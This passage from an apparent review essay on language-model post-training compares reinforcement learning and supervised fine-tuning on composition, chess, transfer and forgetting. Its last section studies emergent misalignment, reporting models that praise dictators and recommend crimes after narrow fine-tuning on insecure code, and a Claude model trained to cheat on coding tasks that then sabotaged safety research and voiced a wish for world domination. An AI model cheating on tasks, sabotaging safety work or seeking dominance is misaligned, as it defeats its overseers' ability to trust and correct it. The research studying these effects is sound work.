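| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. On five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where the trained models' lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew.

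Reinforcement learning also changed the model's mistakes. Beforehand, the model ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards, none of its answers did this, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. The new skill carried over to the number puzzle Countdown, where accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown.

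Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have patterns for combining operations, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. The model's mistakes support this objection. Llama 3.1 probably learned from code that function calls can be nested, but the preparatory training used about 116,000 examples with exactly one function each, which may have taught it to ignore nesting. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that the preparatory training had suppressed.

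Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe their result in *Select and Improve* as being in tension with this one. They renamed the numbers 0 to 10 and linked arithmetic problems on them so that each answer fed into the next. When supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems.

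The results may conflict because the studies trained models on different problems. Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to pairs of problems, which their starting model could often solve given many attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three problems, and a model that had never seen a chain probably solved too few to learn from. Qu's experiment with two string operations failed in the same way when the models had never solved a combined problem before reinforcement learning.

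Practising skills separately doesn't seem to be enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not improve the combined tasks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B reached only 10% accuracy in what it calls the zero-shot setting after imitating demonstrations of combined tasks, compared with 37% after learning the individual skills by imitation and their combination by reinforcement learning.

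### The edge of competence

The most direct evidence on which problems to train on comes from the arithmetic experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty, from 7–10 operations to 17–20, and counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses. Pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems were just beyond the pretraining range of 2–10 operations, a level of difficulty the researchers call the edge of competence. It did not improve when the problems were already familiar or far too hard.

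They also compared ways of splitting a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems of 11 to 14 operations. By their estimate, one reinforcement-learning problem with six attempts takes about as much computing power as mid-training on 20,000 tokens. Using a fifth of the total for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems in that range, while using four-fifths worked better on problems of 15 to 20 operations. On these harder problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Mid-training apparently supplied solutions that reinforcement learning could extend, so comparing only the pretrained and final models would overstate what reinforcement learning contributed.

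### Chess

Chess has human training data, as language does, but each position has a limited number of legal moves, and a computer can check each one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on games from the website Lichess. They removed every game containing a position used in later training or testing. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, reinforcement learning on chess puzzles rewarded the models only when every move matched the solution.

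Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 to 680 million weights, the researchers found that they could predict the final single-attempt score from

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

L is the pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token), C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference value of C. The function f gives the expected score at C₀, which is higher when the loss is lower. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows mainly with the amount of pretraining data. At the largest C₀, models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher (rank correlation −0.99). The formula holds only over the range of computing power tested, but the same pattern appeared in a billion-weight language model trained on mathematics.

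So better pretraining gave reinforcement learning a higher starting point and faster progress. Reinforcement learning remained at least as worthwhile, since its best share of the total budget rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million.

These results all measure success on one attempt. Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, rose during reinforcement learning in the smallest of these models but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16.

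To see why, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning in a model with 50 million weights. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong top-ranked move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. These two effects push pass@16 in opposite directions, so it can stay flat even when results on individual puzzles change a lot.

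Uniform sharpening does not explain the changes well. The researchers raised all of the fine-tuned model's move probabilities to the same power, as in the power sampling used for mathematics. The best-fitting power, 1.35, removed only 17% of the difference between the fine-tuned model's probabilities and those after reinforcement learning.

However, repeated sampling can still find moves with a probability below 5%. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing in 16 attempts and a 93% chance in 64. Many of these discoveries may therefore be elicitation of moves the models could already produce, although a puzzle that needs several unlikely moves in a row can be much harder to solve this way. In their written continuations, the models considered more alternatives and chose better among them but barely looked further ahead, which suggests a limit to what they learned.

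### When reinforcement learning creates

These studies suggest that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve when the model already has the parts of a solution, sometimes solves the training problems and isn't already solving almost all of them. But the clearest gains were on problems harder than those used for training. The letter-rewriting model trained on difficulties 1 to 3 and then solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5. Training on problems with two functions helped with problems with four, and training on 11 to 14 arithmetic operations helped with up to 20. Rewards made a procedure reliable on problems the model could sometimes solve, and the same procedure then worked on longer ones. None of these experiments shows a model learning directly from problems it never solves.

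Rewarding correct answers does not always improve a model. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model to solve arithmetic problems only by working forwards from the starting number. When it had to find the starting number from the result, it was right 10.7% of the time before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterwards, which is close to guessing among the eleven possible answers. Correct guesses were rewarded, but the model had not used a better method that the rewards could reinforce. A model taught to work both forwards and backwards learned to match the method to the problem, and its overall accuracy rose from 47% to 96%.

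The parts don't always have to come from pretraining. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. One side wins every game that isn't drawn, so even very weak players receive some reward. But a language model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so it would rarely be rewarded.

### Is a combination of old parts new?

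These results leave open whether reinforcement learning created anything new, since every long solution consists of known steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with merely continuing for longer. Going from two nested functions to three, for example, may be little more than repetition. Zhang and colleagues found that correct solutions to longer arithmetic problems more often had structures unlike those in the familiar setting, but longer problems also allow many more structures.

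Macro contractions are harder to dismiss, because they replace several steps with a single step that never appeared in the training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare them to lemmas in mathematics. A lemma can bring a theorem within practical reach, even though a longer proof could establish the same result from the same axioms. The definition of creation used here depends on practical reach, so a combination can count as a new ability even when all its parts are old.

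These experiments don't show whether it is also a new mechanism, because they examined the models' outputs rather than their internal states. A model that contracts "bae" directly to "a" might apply two old rules in successive layers without writing "bc", or it might have learned a single new rule. Activation patching could help tell these apart. If the model passes through "bc" internally, replacing that intermediate result should change the answer in a predictable way.

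There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning produces a different approach to a problem. The model taught to work forwards did not learn to work backwards, and Qwen3-4B never used the fourth circuit simplification. *OMEGA* likewise found that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Most of these experiments used small models or short training runs, so they don't show that longer training of a larger model would also fail.

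Results from these artificial worlds could understate or overstate how much post-training widens generalisation in large language models. The chess models use only 81 different tokens and need no knowledge of the world, and the researchers caution against reading their numbers as predictions for language models. Natural text contains fragments of a vast number of procedures, so a large language model may have more parts to combine than these small models. But real problems rarely come sorted by difficulty and with a perfect checker, which makes it harder to keep a model training on problems it can only sometimes solve.

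## Transfer to unfamiliar tasks, and forgetting

The puzzle models were tested on longer problems with the same rules. Transfer is harder because the task itself changes. Training on one task can also make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. The best-known claim about which kind of post-training transfers better is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

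The study used two tasks whose rules could be changed between training and testing. In the first, a card game, the model gets four cards and has to make 24, using each number exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave the new values. With a king, a 2, a 3 and a 4, for example, the model can answer 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 under the training rule. Under the test rule the same formula makes 27, so the model has to find another, such as 13 + 3 + 2 × 4. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to answer with turns such as "slightly right".

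The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows success under the changed rules, measured for navigation as the share of individual steps that were right.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
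| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In every row, SFT lost more than reinforcement learning gained. The fall from 81% to 1% probably happened because the model kept giving compass directions, which are wrong under the new rule, rather than because it lost the ability to navigate. Chu and colleagues saw something similar when they applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint that had already been through too much SFT. The model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

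Habits learned in training explain less of the results when only the images change. Reinforcement learning on black suits raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. But SFT never learned the image version of the card game well, even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this. The red-suit result is therefore little evidence of how well SFT transfers when it does learn the training task.

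The success of reinforcement learning also depended on repeated feedback and prior SFT. The model could revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. Training improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round. Without any SFT beforehand, every run failed because the base model gave rambling responses in which the checker found no answer to reward.

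### The method or the data?

Every SFT example of the card game used the same rule, so the model could do well in training without reading it. Lin and Zhang (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. When they varied the prompts during training, the model generalised well to instructions absent from training, with no loss on the original ones. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations improved transfer to harder tasks, including card problems with five cards and larger boards in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

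Other replies also suggest that the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning depends on the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap in models that read images and text. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) finds that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning when given enough data from a suitable source. It also cites a study in which SFT on long written reasoning improved reasoning in other fields. The size of the improvement depended on the length of training, the quality and structure of the data, and the ability of the base model. A short training run on a weak model could therefore understate how well SFT generalises.

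These results weaken the claim that SFT can only memorise. But reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, since it achieved the same results without the carefully chosen data that SFT needed.

The card and navigation tests are also close to the training tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared how well models trained on mathematics do on other kinds of reasoning. According to the summary in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, SFT improved general reasoning less than reinforcement learning did. This agrees with Chu and colleagues, on tasks less like those used in training, but it leaves open whether the cause is the training method or the text that SFT imitates.

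### Staying close to the base model

One explanation for both possibilities is that SFT trains the model to imitate someone else's answers, however unlike its own writing they are, while reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts and can only strengthen things it already does. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning therefore tends to find the solution to a new task that is closest to the base model, and that this closeness preserves older skills.

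Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated on prompts from the new task:

divergence = sum over all answers of base probability × ln(base probability ÷ trained probability).

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in its own style 50% of the time, correctly in a textbook's style 5% of the time, and wrongly the other 45%. Reinforcement learning and SFT on the textbook might both reduce the errors to 1%. Reinforcement learning might leave the two styles at 90% and 9%, in the same ratio as before, while SFT might leave them at 1% and 98%. The divergence between the base model and the trained model is about 1.4 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SFT, so the SFT model should have forgotten more.

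*RL's Razor* found that forgetting in its experiments depended on this divergence, not on the choice of algorithm. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as R² = 0.96, so the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. If this held generally, a developer could estimate how much a model would forget using only data from the new task.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. GRPO again produced smaller divergences and less forgetting than SFT, but across all models, methods and datasets the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Noise may have weakened the correlation, because each divergence was estimated from 100 examples. The tasks may also matter, since *RL's Razor* used mostly synthetic ones. *RL's Razor* also does not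 explain why a shift on a new task should disrupt old knowledge, and leaves open whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

*Retaining by Doing* also reports that SFT on answers produced by reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to come from imitating text that the model would rarely have written, rather than from imitation itself. This would also explain why the choice of demonstrations matters so much.

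### Counting what a model loses

These experiments compare training runs that researchers set up for the purpose. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead compares nearly 30 pairs of existing models, before and after further training. It compares their answers question by question, because averages can hide losses. For example, a model might answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly both before and after training, yet get 12% of the questions newly wrong and another 12% newly right. The paper calls the newly wrong share forgetting and the newly right share backward transfer.

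Some of these changes are luck. A model that guesses among k options is right once for every k − 1 times it is wrong, so the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. The expected forgetting from luck alone is

(share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after.

In the example, this is (0.3 ÷ 3) × 0.3, or 3%, which leaves 9% as real forgetting. The correction assumes that a model without the answer is equally likely to guess any option, and that its guesses before and after training are independent.

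The table shows the corrected figures for six post-trained models and their base models. The last column covers written mathematics problems, mostly from competitions.

| Base model | Post-trained version | Forgotten | Newly correct | Newly correct in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill | 9.3% | 15.4% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMath2 | 28.8% | 4.2% | 14.6% |
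| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 6.7% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1-Distill | 6.0% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ | 5.4% | 10.3% | 54.8% |

The same Llama base model forgot about three times as much when it was trained into OpenMath2, a mathematics specialist, as when it was trained into R1-Distill. Two models trained on programming problems also forgot a lot, 15% and 18%. Harmon and colleagues conclude that a broad mix of training data protects old abilities, and that choosing SFT or reinforcement learning makes a negligible difference.

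That is only weak evidence against *RL's Razor*, because the models also differed in their data, starting points and length of training, and reinforcement learning often came after SFT on other models' text, as it did in QwQ. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning, forgot only 1.3%, but it got just 1.4% newly right, so it had probably hardly changed. The study does undermine the rule of thumb that a model trained by reinforcement learning will have forgotten little, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included the reinforcement learning method GRPO, forgot 21%.

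Some of the forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often did not follow the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The programming models put answers inside code, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Using another language model to extract the answers reduced such outliers without changing the overall trends. The "culture" category, which had some of the heaviest losses, contains only two tests, one on sport and one on film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues say that a model may still have knowledge it no longer shows, and that many gains likewise reflect better elicitation.

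Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) count changes in behaviour as forgetting too. Their framework, *CapTrack*, uses 28 benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They further trained seven released models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with legal or medical data. All seven had already been post-trained, so the study measures how a second round changes the results of the first.

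SFT on instructions lowered scores by an average of 12.7% of their original value, compared with 2.4% for DPO. When training conditions were matched, DPO lowered them by 2.7%, so differences in the data don't explain the gap. Running DPO after SFT also recovered some of the loss. In the Llama models trained on legal data, the drop in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Tests of factual knowledge would have missed much of this. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 16.4% lower on multilingual tasks. SFT on legal data made Gemma models 55% less willing to attempt tasks with missing information, and cut the length of their answers by 39%. Refusing an incomplete request or answering briefly may be what a law firm wants, so "drift" is a fairer word for these changes than "forgetting". (Behaviour can drift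 much further than this, into misconduct unrelated to the training data.)

DPO also trains on ready-made answers, so its stability doesn't fit the simplest version of the closeness explanation, in which a model has to write its own training text to avoid drifting. The reference model in the DPO loss may instead keep the trained model close to its starting point. Thede and colleagues also reduced forgetting with two more direct ways of keeping a model close, averaging the new weights with the old ones and training only a small set of added weights. In both cases, the more the method protected old abilities, the less the model improved on legal tasks.

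The two studies' findings about data conflict. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with general instructions, some abilities declined less and others declined more. Their runs were better controlled than Harmon and colleagues' comparisons but much smaller, with 60,000 SFT examples, half of which were general in the original mixture. Removing the general half also gave mixed results. Narrow data may do serious damage only in longer training runs.

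### Reasoning without pretraining

Another way to test how much post-training depends on pretraining is to skip pretraining. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) did this in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, a position paper from June. They fine-tuned two versions of the Qwen2.5 architecture at each of four sizes, one starting from the released pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Both were trained on the same solutions to mathematics or programming problems, about 100 billion tokens in all. A third version was first trained on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the amount used to pretrain Qwen2.5. The table gives single-attempt scores for the models with 14 billion weights. The competition column averages four contests, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

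| Pretraining | Fine-tuned | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trillion tokens | No (lenient grading) | 56.5% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| None | Yes | 79.2% | 29.0% | 51.0% |
| 10 billion tokens | Yes | 88.0% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| 18 trillion tokens | Yes | 92.5% | 44.8% | 60.3% |

The models that started from random weights did far better than the pretrained model did before fine-tuning, and scored 9 to 16 points below it after fine-tuning. In competition mathematics, the small amount of general text closed 84% of the remaining gap. However, the smallest model did worse with this text than without it. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the text supplied basic language and better starting weights, since it was not deliberately selected to include mathematics or code.

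They argue that post-training works mainly by fitting the distribution of the tests, because a random network should have learned nothing useful if post-training only unlocked what pretraining had put there. This is a good argument against the extreme form of the elicitation view. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), for instance, maintains that post-training can never produce a capability that pretraining didn't supply, because SFT on 1,000 examples was enough to match the reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview. Both findings can be true, since a thousand examples are enough only when the ability is nearly there already, while millions can build a new one.

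The random-weight models still depended indirectly on pretraining, because they learned from solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which were both pretrained. Their training also used 100 billion tokens, as much as Olmo 3's entire mid-training, so this is an unusual case from which to generalise about post-training.

The 14-billion-weight model without pretraining must have learned methods that work on new problems of the same type, so "fitting a distribution" shouldn't suggest memorised answers. The datasets' makers had removed problems that resembled the tests, and the model also solved 25% of the problems from a contest held in November 2025, months after the mathematics dataset came out.

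They failed on other types of task. Without pretraining, models trained on mathematics scored zero on programming, and vice versa. The pretrained models did hardly better. After training on programming, the one with 14 billion weights solved 0.1% of MATH-500. Its base model had solved more than half under lenient grading, but only 13.6% under strict grading, which also depends on the answer's format. If the programming model put its answers into code, as Harmon and colleagues' specialists did, it may have forgotten less mathematics than its score suggests.

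The experiment shows that a large amount of SFT can create narrow reasoning skills, but it doesn't show that SFT does so in a model that already has them. A pretrained model may reach the same score in a different way, and its faster progress early in training suggests that it does. Hassid and colleagues also chose tests that need little world knowledge, where pretraining should matter least. They did not try reinforcement learning, which they say depends on pretraining.

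## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that has security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning generalised broadly, since the training data covered one kind of task and the models' behaviour changed on many others.

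How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In most such studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or more for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude nonsense.

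In a control for the original experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. Models trained on these examples showed little of the broad misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, training on secure code didn't cause it either. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant supplied such code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

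### What sort of character would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which Anthropic published in February, offers an explanation. Pretraining text is full of people, real and fictional, and predicting what they write next requires some model of their goals, beliefs and habits. Marks and colleagues use "personas" for the characters a language model learns to simulate in this way. On their account, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly interact with that character.

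The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats training examples as evidence. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over characters that the Assistant might be. When post-training teaches the model to give answer y to prompt x, characters likely to give that answer gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols,

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would answer x with y.

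Suppose a model gives 98.9% of the weight to a helpful expert, who writes insecure code unasked 2% of the time, 1% to a careless programmer, who does so 30% of the time, and 0.1% to a malicious programmer, who does so 60% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the malicious programmer's weight to 2.6%, and five examples raise it to 76%. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the weights barely move. This would explain the security-course control. It also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers reword training prompts to request the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general.

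The arithmetic shouldn't be taken literally, because it implies that one character would have nearly all the weight after 6,000 examples, yet Betley and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers only a minority of the time. That character could be someone who misbehaves only occasionally, but then the theory becomes hard to test. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict view, that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence, somewhat too strong.

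The theory predicts other odd results. Models trained to use archaic names for birds can answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. A model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German will respond in German when told to be Pangolin, even though its training contained no demonstrations of this. *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary from Anthropic, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training prevented both effects.

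These explanations came after the results, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be. Most insecure code on the web comes from careless programmers, so the theory could also have explained the models staying harmless. This objection is weaker for the bird names, which few modern writers use, and for the insecure code if the examples look deliberate, as many do.

Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach a model new things. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows the syntax Anthropic's models use to call tools, so the model must learn it later. They also allow that the Assistant may not be one consistent character. They argue that a long enough prompt can shift the distribution again, and use this to explain attacks that show a model many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

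### Features for bad characters

If narrow training selects an existing character, the model should already represent that character before the training starts. A group at OpenAI looked for such a representation in GPT-4o in 2025, using a sparse autoencoder to split internal states into features. As Marks and colleagues describe the result, several features for misaligned personas became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening the most influential one, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

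Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis in four open chat models of 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers about the same subjects. In the models trained on harmful answers, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to unlock an "uncensored" assistant became stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and being an assistant became weaker.

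The researchers picked 126 of the strengthened features by hand and added each to the internal states of a model that had not received the harmful training. Twenty-five of them caused coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an evil or uncensored mode. At the most effective strength, it produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning of the same model. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never caused misalignment. Suppressing one feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced its misalignment rate to about 1%.

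The misalignment doesn't seem to come from a single evil character. Gemma 2's three strongest features each produced a different kind of answer to the same question: a wish for universal worship, rigid rules for men and women, and rhetoric urging a crowd to act. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict how much misalignment that feature caused.

Vetter and colleagues used fixed dictionaries of features, so they could detect old features becoming stronger or weaker but not new ones forming. Looking for a base model's circuit in its fine-tuned version has the same limitation. The results from Vetter and colleagues show that existing features are enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether fine-tuning also adds something.

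### Removing the structure before it is used

A stronger test is to find the relevant structure first and then remove it during the harmful training. Nadaf did this in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that the speaker was careful. Since the responses were identical, differences between the internal states had to come from how the speaker was described. The main differences formed a subspace (a small set of directions) for each of four subjects, including medicine and code.

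The four subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% expected for random subspaces. About 82% of the shared structure lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. Nadaf then intervened on the shared structure in several ways, each with its own control.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from internal states throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned, down from 27.7% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
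| Removing it only after fine-tuning | Misalignment reduced by 36% | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Adding it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Blocking weight updates along it during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without blocking |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained on. Its score for giving such advice fell from 90% to zero, which makes the absence of broader misbehaviour less surprising. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, or any character at all. Nadaf did not run the tests that could rule this out, and did not measure the model's general abilities with the subspace removed.

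The third row also needs care because its subspace separates reckless speakers from careful ones, so adding it should make the model act recklessly, much as an instruction to be reckless would. The more informative result is that separate harmful fine-tunes shifted models in nearly the same internal direction. The shifts from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. We would expect this if different kinds of harmful training all strengthen one existing structure.

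The structure also seems easier to recruit than to remove. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning left most of the misalignment in place, and three attempts to edit the structure out of the weights also failed. After one of these edits, about 97% of the structure reappeared in the part of the internal states that the edit was meant to clear.

Nadaf's evidence on the security-course control is mixed. The first weight update from insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first update from the same code with an educational request. The difference was about 7% of the effect they shared, and ordinary chat data raised the probability as much as insecure code did. After training, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers less often (1.8% to 5.2%) than those trained on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%). The control that best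 supports the persona explanation therefore didn't reduce misalignment in this model's answers, perhaps because the overall effect was so weak.

### Looking for the origin in pretraining

Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, so these experiments don't show that it came from pretraining. Post-training might have created or sharpened it. The subspace overlaps with a direction for being an assistant, although removing that overlap didn't change the main result.

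Better evidence on timing comes from the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, where Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for a direction for an evil character as well as one for sycophancy. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and let the model continue the story. They then subtracted the internal states for a harmless Alex from those for the evil one. After only about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, out of several trillion, the resulting direction had close to its full effect on the checkpoint it came from. It also made the fully post-trained model more evil, though DPO weakened this effect more than SFT or reinforcement learning did.

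The direction for an evil character thus exists before post-training in Olmo 3. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not fine-tune the model on harmful examples, so they could not check whether narrow training uses the same direction.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace their persona features to kinds of text. The pretraining data of their four models are private, so in August 2026 they used one million web documents from Olmo 3's public training data. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of the 23 features. The top documents included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and coercion, and accounts in which the writer presents violence as self-defence. Sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone across many subjects.

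If such texts had taught the model its bad characters, training it on more of them might bring those characters out. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top documents, and 21 of the 23 features became stronger, but the models didn't become coherently misaligned. After the researchers turned the documents into answers to suitable questions, keeping the human wording and tone, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

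They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on 1,000 of these pairs raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents had a smaller effect, so the villainous content contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant, and that text written as an assistant's answer does this much more efficiently than a story about a villain.

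It is unclear whether the format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training on human writing can also cause broad misalignment. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most popular or the least popular answer to each. Both sets caused misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. Forum posts are already written as answers to questions, which may be what the web documents lacked. But it is odd for good chemistry answers to make a model misaligned, and some of the effect may come from any training that moves the model away from its usual way of answering.

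Matching documents to features can only show a correlation. Testing whether pretraining text causes later misbehaviour requires changing that text and training again. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did this in a small artificial world. Each prompt was a sequence of abstract steps, and each task asked for particular steps from it. Every task had two acceptable answers, such as the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned.

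They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 small (about 120 million weights) on a mixture of aligned and misaligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give the aligned ones. Next, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain, a domain being the set of steps a prompt can contain. On the hardest task, the spread of misaligned answers to other domains was 15% when they had made up all of the pretraining data and 7% when they had made up 32.5% of it. The model pretrained only on misaligned answers had also learned them better in the domain it was fine-tuned on, but the spread relative to that was still higher, at 37% compared with 20%. On the easiest task, the pretraining mixture made little difference.

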